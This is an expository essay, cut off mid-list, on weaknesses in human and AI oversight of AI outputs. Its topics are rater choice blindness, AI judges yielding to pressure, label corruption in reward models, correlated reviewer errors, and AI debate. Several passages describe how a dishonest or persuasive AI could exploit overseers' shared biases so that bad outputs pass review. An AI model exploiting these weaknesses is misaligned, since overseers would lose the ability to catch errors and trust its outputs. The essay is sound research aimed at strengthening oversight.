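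In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later work on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

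Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* applies the method to the kind of rating that RLHF depends on. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to compare 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's training data, shown side by side, and pick the better response in each pair. For half the pairs, a second page then showed a single response, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. In four of these cases, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected.

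The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 participants objected to none of their four. The written justifications fall into four groups.

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
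| Praise too vague to trace to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The substituted response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this substitute as "specific and accurate" and said it would clear up misconceptions.

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the 91% figure suggests. Participants clearly invented reasons for the wrong response in about a fifth of cases. In over a third, they wrote about the response they had actually chosen, so they still had some memory of it. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap during the experiment described the swapping afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and assumed the website had made a mistake, or worked it out later. Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference to training, because a rater who notices and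 says nothing produces the same record as one who doesn't notice. It does matter for remedies, because an organisation could help reviewers who notice but say nothing by making it easier to object.

The task probably made swaps hard to spot. Participants saw only one response on the second page, whereas professional rating software often keeps both in view. Many of their preferences must also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. A pharmacist who had just rejected the warfarin reply would be more likely to notice a screen showing that she had approved it.

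Still, the experiment helps explain why a reviewer's sincere report that nothing influenced her is weak evidence. The report is informative only to the extent that influenced reviewers are less likely to make it. Participants let 91% of the false choices pass, so even if they never objected to a genuine one, the absence of an objection favoured "this was really her choice" by a ratio of at most 1.10. People may be better or worse at reporting a persuasive influence than at noticing a swapped text. But the same difficulty arises, because a reviewer whom the adviser has convinced about short-term ibuprofen also remembers weighing the evidence, and when asked for her reasons, she can give the adviser's argument in good faith.

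Giving reasons for a preference may even strengthen it. Wu cites experiments in which researchers falsely attributed choices of faces to people, who then made later choices in line with the false ones. Wu also cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

Wu then ran a similar test on 15 AI models acting as judges. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The researcher replied with a calm remark that named the rejected response as the model's choice, such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked the model to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false remark in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

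This looks much better than the human result, but the models had the advantage of being able to reread their earlier choice and reasoning in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a choice at first, without reasoning, four became significantly more likely to accept the false remark. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained nearly perfect either way. Some models may therefore just be matching one piece of text against another, rather than using knowledge of their own preferences.

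Mild pressure had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the researcher described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since many pairs were close, but the researcher gave no argument for any of them.

Wu's third experiment tested how a reward model is affected when many of the recorded preferences are wrong. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data, reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two small reward models on the results. Developers commonly test reward models by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by 0.9 percentage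 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

Other measures changed far more. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses halved once Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. A developer could compensate for a uniformly smaller gap by training harder, so changes in which response the smaller model scored higher are more worrying. With 30% of labels reversed, it disagreed with the uncorrupted version on 20% of test pairs. This rose to 40% when Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the weakest preferences. A rater's choice is also most likely to depend on how someone presents the question when the preference is weak.

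Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. When half the labels were reversed, which leaves no information in them, the uncorrupted model scored the picks no higher than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

There are gaps between the three experiments. In the first, participants made their choices before Wu swapped anything, so the swaps corrupted no labels, and the study does not estimate how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Production reward models are also much larger and may tolerate more errors. The third experiment does show that if raters' choices went wrong on this scale, the usual accuracy test would be a poor way to detect it.

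### Opinions in suggested wording

A reviewer may also use AI to write her report. If she types "This interaction is mainly a concern" and her software suggests "with long-term use", she can adopt the claim without reading an argument for it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of influence in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

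Whether writers notice a slant seems to depend on whether they share it. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a small study, people wrote film reviews with software that made one-sided suggestions. Writers whose own opinion matched the slant did not realise that the system was biased. One of them realised that the software had never suggested anything negative only after the researchers revealed it. Another had noticed the negative suggestions, but thought the system knew that the film was bad. Writers who disagreed with the slant did notice it. One decided that the review had become too gloomy and made it kinder, while another became more negative and said afterwards, "I was convinced". A reviewer who already believes that a few days of ibuprofen is harmless is therefore badly placed to notice an adviser's bias in that direction.

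One proposed explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that the software draws the writer's attention to a suggestion while she is still working out what she thinks. She then rewrites the suggestion in her own tone and adds her own experiences and reasoning, so the suggestion's framing ends up in text that feels like her own. The researchers say their work is not strictly causal and applies mainly to systems with opinionated suggestions.

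Reviewers who form a view beforehand may still be influenced. Saumure and Meyer, in *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, had people write an opinionated message and then showed them a GPT-4 revision that was more positive or more negative. The revisions still substantially influenced what people wrote. This suggests that a reviewer's independent verdict is safer if she records it before the AI system can edit it.

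People's judgments can drift even when no text argues for the change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had people repeatedly judge whether faces looked more sad or more happy, alongside an AI system biased towards "more sad". In one version, they told 50 participants that this partner was another person. The participants' own rate of "more sad" judgments rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. Because they thought their partner was human, a belief that machines have better judgment cannot explain the change. The shift is small, but someone who reviews one system's output every day has far more exposure to it than these participants did.

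### Whether warnings and training help

The simplest protection is to label a text as AI-generated or possibly biased. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including research by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on biased AI suggestions, and concludes that such labels do not reliably reduce a text's influence.

More specific information about AI's influence can also fail to change people's preferences. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Over 11,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, more competent and more privileged, among other things. The writers objected to many of these distortions,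 but they preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers had made them aware of these.

The researchers then reduced the distortions by training reward models on this data, but writers accepted the resulting text less often. A developer who trains for acceptance therefore has a reason to leave the distortions in. In further tests with 8,798 readers, the more distorting versions were also more persuasive.

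Fan and colleagues had more success with a lesson on how training shapes what language models write. In their interactive tutorial, LLMimic, participants play the role of a model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and then pick whichever of two responses a reward model scores higher, watching their own score change as they go. The tutorial includes examples of how models learn to use emotional appeals and personalisation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

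The 274 participants then met an AI agent that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, to hand over money for no particular reason, or to book a featured hotel. The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of a 4% to 65% reduction. Participants met the agent soon after the tutorial, so the experiment does not show how long the protection lasts.

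For oversight, it matters whether people resisted bad persuasion specifically or persuasion in general. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of honest outputs and 60% of manipulative ones. If a course makes her reject a third of everything she used to approve, those figures fall to 60% and 40%. She is still 1.5 times as likely to approve an honest output as a manipulative one, so her approval is no stronger as evidence of honesty than it was before. She lets less manipulation through, but she now rejects 40% of honest outputs instead of 10%.

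The results are mixed on whether the tutorial made people more discerning. The agent succeeded less often in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity. But among people who did pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent that stated no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). The tutorial did not reduce trust in AI significantly more than the video did. These are weak hints of greater discernment, because the payment averages leave out everyone who refused.

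Another experiment, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, shows the harm of suspicion more clearly. ChatGPT had three turns to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and towards the consensus of academic economists, with instructions not to invent evidence or deceive anyone. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so distrust of the source led them to resist arguments that were probably sound. A reviewer who has learned to distrust the health adviser might likewise reject both its mistaken reply about ibuprofen and the correct one.

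## Why more reviewers may make the same mistake

Reviewers can still make mistakes after warnings and training, so an organisation might have several people check every output. Suppose three people separately review the health adviser's replies, and the company running it withholds any reply that at least one of them rejects. The warfarin reply then reaches the patient only if all three miss the mistake.

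### How a shared weakness limits redundancy

Having several reviewers check the same output is what engineers call redundancy. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that another will miss the same output. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of bad outputs, 9% will get past two reviewers and 2.7% will get past three.

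But some bad outputs may fool everyone for the same reason. Perhaps none of the reviewers has heard of the drug interaction, or all of them trust a reply that mentions a clinical guideline. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because one cause affects them all. Let c be the share of bad outputs that fool every reviewer, and let u be the rate at which each reviewer independently misses the others. Then:

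share of bad outputs that n reviewers all miss = c + (1 − c) × u^n

If c is 0.2 and u is 0.125, each reviewer still misses 30% of bad outputs, so testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem. The last column of the table gives the chance that all reviewers approve an honest output divided by the chance that they all approve a bad one, assuming each reviewer independently approves 90% of honest outputs.

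| Reviewers | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if 20% of bad outputs fool everyone | Ratio for unanimous approval, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 3.0 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 20.0% | 1.7 |

Adding reviewers never gets the miss rate below 20%. Each reviewer after the second also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence that an output is honest, because later reviewers catch hardly any more bad outputs but still reject honest ones. By the tenth reviewer, unanimous approval is weaker evidence than approval from a single reviewer.

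An organisation could estimate c by planting outputs that it knows are bad. If one reviewer misses a share m₁ of them and a pair both miss a share m₂, the model implies:

c = (m₂ − m₁²) / (1 + m₂ − 2m₁)

In the example, m₁ is 0.3 and m₂ is 0.2125, which gives an estimate of 0.2. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which outputs are planted. If the person choosing them has the same weakness as the reviewers, she will leave out the outputs that fool everyone.

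Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson put 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all bad outputs fool each reviewer 50% of the time and the other half fool each reviewer 10% of the time. Each reviewer misses 30% on average, but two reviewers both miss 13%, rather than the 9% expected if their mistakes were independent, even if they never influence each other.

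### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for relying on many judges. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches certainty as the group grows. This doesn't hold when the voters' errors share a common cause. In the example above, even a very large group would approve the 20% of bad outputs that fool everyone.

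Later jury theorems allow for correlated votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits Philip Boland and Krishna Ladha with the result behind a useful formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their votes, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they always match. In the common-cause example, the correlation between two reviewers' errors on bad outputs is about 0.58. Three reviewers are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and an unlimited number to only about 1.7.

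The limit holds even when outputs don't divide neatly into those that fool everyone and those that don't. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate for majority votes when voters' impressions combine a shared influence with individual noise. If each voter is wrong 30% of the time and their impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 23% of the time even with unlimited voters. At a correlation of 0.2, the minimum is about 12%.

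### Two people watching one machine

Aviation research has directly tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick and pressed buttons when it passed points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events, but failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told participants that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

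On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If each person misses about 31% of unannounced events and their misses are independent, two people should both miss the same event about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events.

The aid itself was probably a common cause. In another experiment that Skitka reports, people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 out of six unannounced events, while people without one missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The events were therefore easy to see, but the aid gave people a reason to stop looking, and it gave both members of a pair the same reason. The pairs were an imperfect test of redundancy, though, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so a pair provided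 less than two people's full attention.

Some participants also learned about both kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among people told only that they must verify the aid's instructions. This extra training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

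Published accounts differ on which errors the training reduced. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reports that it reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing an event the aid didn't flag), while another summary of what appears to be the same student experiment states the reverse. The averages in the NASA report support the 2000 article, whose version also makes more sense because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue when the aid misses an event. A parallel experiment found that automation bias persisted in crews of pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

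### Less effort when someone else is checking

A pair can also fail because each person does less, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this with 36 people doing tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. Those who believed a colleague was monitoring the same automated process checked it significantly less than those who worked alone. Even with both members' checks combined, pairs did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

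Cymek's later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), show that a team's advantage over one person depends on individual accountability. Participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams outperformed one person.

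Loafing may not explain the whole loss. If two people each find a quarter fewer failures than a solo worker, and their misses are independent, together they should find more than the solo worker unless the solo worker finds over about 89% of failures. Either solo workers did that well, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the remaining advantage.

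In the common-cause model, loafing raises u, while a shared bias or a gap in everyone's knowledge contributes to c. Individual feedback should reduce loafing, and an organisation can provide it by planting known bad outputs and telling each reviewer which ones she missed. But three diligent reviewers who have never heard of the warfarin interaction can still all approve the reply. Paying them for accuracy may not help either, as Recchia's freelancers showed.

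### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires redundancy for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where European Union or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

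Having two officers verify a face match separately is useful because an officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed it may defer. But both can still make the same mistake. When a system that searches a large database for the closest face is wrong, it often returns someone who looks very like the person it is searching for. Both officers then compare the same two similar faces, knowing that the system has proposed a match and that someone else will also check.

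Organisations could reduce loafing by recording each officer's verdict and testing officers with planted false matches. They could reduce deference by mixing the system's proposed matches with pairs of faces that it rejected, so that being shown a pair is no longer evidence of a match. These measures don't help much if the two people look alike. In that case, an officer needs other evidence, such as fingerprints or proof that the person was elsewhere.

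### AI judges as a different kind of reviewer

Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors and language models fail in different ways. Doctors report more major errors when they are exhausted, and they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models don't get tired, which makes an AI judge seem promising as an additional reviewer, but they invent facts, change their answers when someone reorders clinical information, and can give different answers to identical questions.

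AI and human reviewers also have overlapping weaknesses. A language model learns largely from text that people wrote, so it may learn the same misleading rules of thumb. Goel, Strüber and colleagues note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges tend to favour long answers or answers in certain positions, and that human annotators sometimes have these biases as well. Most of the AI judges in Wu's experiments also changed their verdicts under mild pressure.

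*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the overlap. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, on subjects that included facts, deception by AI systems and unsafe actions by agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

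People and AI models share many mistakes, but fewer than AI models share with each other. The correlation was 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. The researchers chose questions that models found difficult, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use.

The difference is hard to use because someone has to decide whom to believe when a person and a model disagree. Making the best choice every time would have given 78% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination afterwards, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the two sources alone. An organisation that withholds an output whenever either reviewer objects doesn't have to choose between them, but it will withhold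 more honest outputs.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies.

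Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. If a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

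*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in a panel of nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns should have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

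Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of questions. That comparison may make people look more independent than they are, because Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as ground truth. A mistake that most people make would count as a correct answer, so this method cannot detect the shared vulnerabilities that matter most for human oversight.

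Even when voters tend to get the same questions wrong, a vote can still pick the right answer if the wrong votes are split among several options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When reviewers can only accept or reject an output, wrong votes can't be split because there is only one wrong verdict.

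These experiments measure c on a fixed set of questions. If a developer trains a model to win the approval of a whole panel, c can rise, because the bad outputs that training rewards are the ones that fool every member. In the three-reviewer example, outputs that fool everyone make up only 20% of the bad outputs before review but more than 99% of the bad outputs that all three approve. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a related concern that AI helpers can guard against a system tricking its human overseer, but not in situations that fool both the human and the helper.

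### Which differences between reviewers help

Buying models from different companies does little by itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models and measured how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If their false approval rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

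In one set of tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Under the formula, making judges more accurate can help more than making them more varied. Suppose two judges each accept 25% of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, so that both accept 13.0% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 11.1%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%.

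Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as reviewers thoroughly convinced of the false claim would.

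Asking a model to think differently does not reliably solve the problem either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to correct for human errors, argue against the usual view or use different information. It found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated without these prompts, and that only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

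Keeping reviewers apart until they have decided seems more useful. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which an AI model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, but in 3% when it answered first. The AI can also influence people. In Shi's data, unassisted groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while groups that had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on 20.6%. People were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

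Amoei and colleagues recommend that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their doctors are wrong on the same cases, using the hospital's own data. In their example, doctors are wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%. The model is still right on 84% of the cases the doctors get wrong, so a second reader can be very useful even when its errors are correlated with theirs. But shared errors are hard to measure when errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and testing enough cases to be confident of the result. At these error rates, doctors and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

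A difference between reviewers lowers c only if it relates to why the others fail. If nobody on the team knows about drug interactions, a pharmacist or a reliable drug table will help more than another careful generalist. If the adviser's wording is what convinces everyone, the team needs someone who assesses the medical question without reading the reply.

Such a reviewer can be valuable even if she is worse overall. Suppose she misses 40% of ordinary bad outputs but only 25% of those that fool the other reviewers. She misses 37% of all bad outputs, while each of the others misses 30%. But if she replaces one member of the three-person team, the share of bad outputs that all three miss falls from 20.2% to 5.5%.

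## Debate and AI critics as help for a human judge

A useful extra reviewer has to notice what the others miss, and such people can be hard to find. An organisation could instead have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. The reviewer of the warfarin reply would then only have to recognise the error when shown it, rather than find it herself.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning this idea into a training method:

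1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can defend their own answer or attack the other's claims.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The developer doesn't need to hold a debate every time someone uses the finished system, because training should already have made false answers rare. The judge's verdicts shape the model, as in RLHF, but in debate an opponent is rewarded for exposing whatever would otherwise have fooled the judge.

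Suppose two AI systems debate whether a patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen for a few days. The first says yes, because warnings about the combination concern long-term use. The second says no. It could raise many other points about bleeding, but it disputes only this claim, quoting a drug table that lists the combination as a serious risk for any length of use. The first replies that the entry concerns high doses, and the second quotes the next line, which covers ordinary doses too. A reviewer with no medical training can now settle the debate by reading two lines of the table.

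Debates can stay short because they follow only the point in dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a range too large for the judge to search. Suppose the range runs up to a trillion. The first system states the total and the number in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds, the two systems disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

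Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes calculations much too long for the judge to follow. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that makes its checks correctly. For human judges, the method depends on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

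### How a shared bias can reverse the verdict

Now suppose that everyone who might judge the warfarin debate believes an over-the-counter painkiller can't do serious harm within a few days. The first system accepts that the table lists a risk, but argues that such tables assume regular use, and that anyone who has taken ibuprofen for a headache knows a few tablets are harmless. Its honest opponent replies, correctly, that bleeding can begin within days in someone on warfarin, and cites a study. The judge rules for the first system because she trusts her own experience more than an unfamiliar study.

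Replacing the judge would not help, because the next one would have the same belief. If the developer trains on these verdicts, both systems learn to steer debates about medicines towards that belief.

This steering makes predictable mistakes much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a judge wrongly settles 5% of small points. If her mistakes are random, a dishonest system can't plan around them and loses 95% of the time. Now suppose she always gets the same points wrong. If the dishonest system can choose among 20 unrelated points on which to end the debate, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that she gets at least one of them wrong.

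Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment without people. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing them. Debate removed most of the judge's errors, but the remaining ones were concentrated on a few digits where the dishonest program could exploit the judge. It could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest program couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

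Irving and colleagues recognised the danger of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. A vote among several judges does little to correct for a belief they all share, because they will tend to make the same errors.

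### Experiments with judges who lacked the facts

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first clear success with human judges. The experiment used hard two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

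In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They accepted the wrong answer in 16% of debates, compared with 40% of consultancies where the expert argued for it.

The researchers also examined why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, which a more skilled debater might fix. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. That is only about seven of roughly 24 mistaken verdicts, but a more skilled dishonest debater might exploit this weakness more often.

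In the same study, debates between copies of GPT-4 gave judges no advantage over consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers estimated that people who had read the whole story would have scored at least 89%. The judges were a select group of 21, chosen from 30 recruits after a training and test phase.

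Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is the best evidence for the idea behind debate, because it suggests that persuasive skill can help the judge when models argue against each other.

But these experiments mostly tested help for the uninformed reviewer, who would have judged well if she had known the facts. The debaters had read the story and the judge hadn't, so even a dishonest debater's quotations gave her information she lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. The judges also had no reason to favour either answer, since the stories were fiction. In 91% of the sessions in Michael's study,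 judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they did not test debate on judges with strong prior views or confirmation bias.

### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

Later experiments recruited people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief (for example, that supersonic aircraft never existed), which made them more likely to accept related false claims. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100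 words. The table shows the share of correct judgments before and after each procedure.

| Judges | One AI consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: about half with a false belief | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Rahman's experiment, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both sceptics and mainstream judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large only for mainstream judges, because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

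The gain in Carro's experiment is larger and statistically significant, but it may overstate how much debate helped the judges. The debate group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had confused these judges into answering at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group began near 50%, so random answers would not have raised its accuracy much. A final score of 57.6% also means that many verdicts were wrong, although the topics were difficult and the debates were short.

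When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not help. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the same pool. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, at least until the AI systems learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.

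These results suggest that debate can weaken a false belief when an opponent presents the case against it. Recchia's participants likewise caught more of a model's errors after reading arguments for both answers. But the debaters in Rahman's and Carro's studies did not know what the judge believed and had not practised exploiting those beliefs.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of deliberate exploitation. They had AI systems debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories. Both systems had to stick to the facts of the story. In some versions, one side's speeches also used a technique aimed at a known human bias:

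- repeating and building on information the judge had seen first (anchoring)
- adding length
- using professional-sounding jargon
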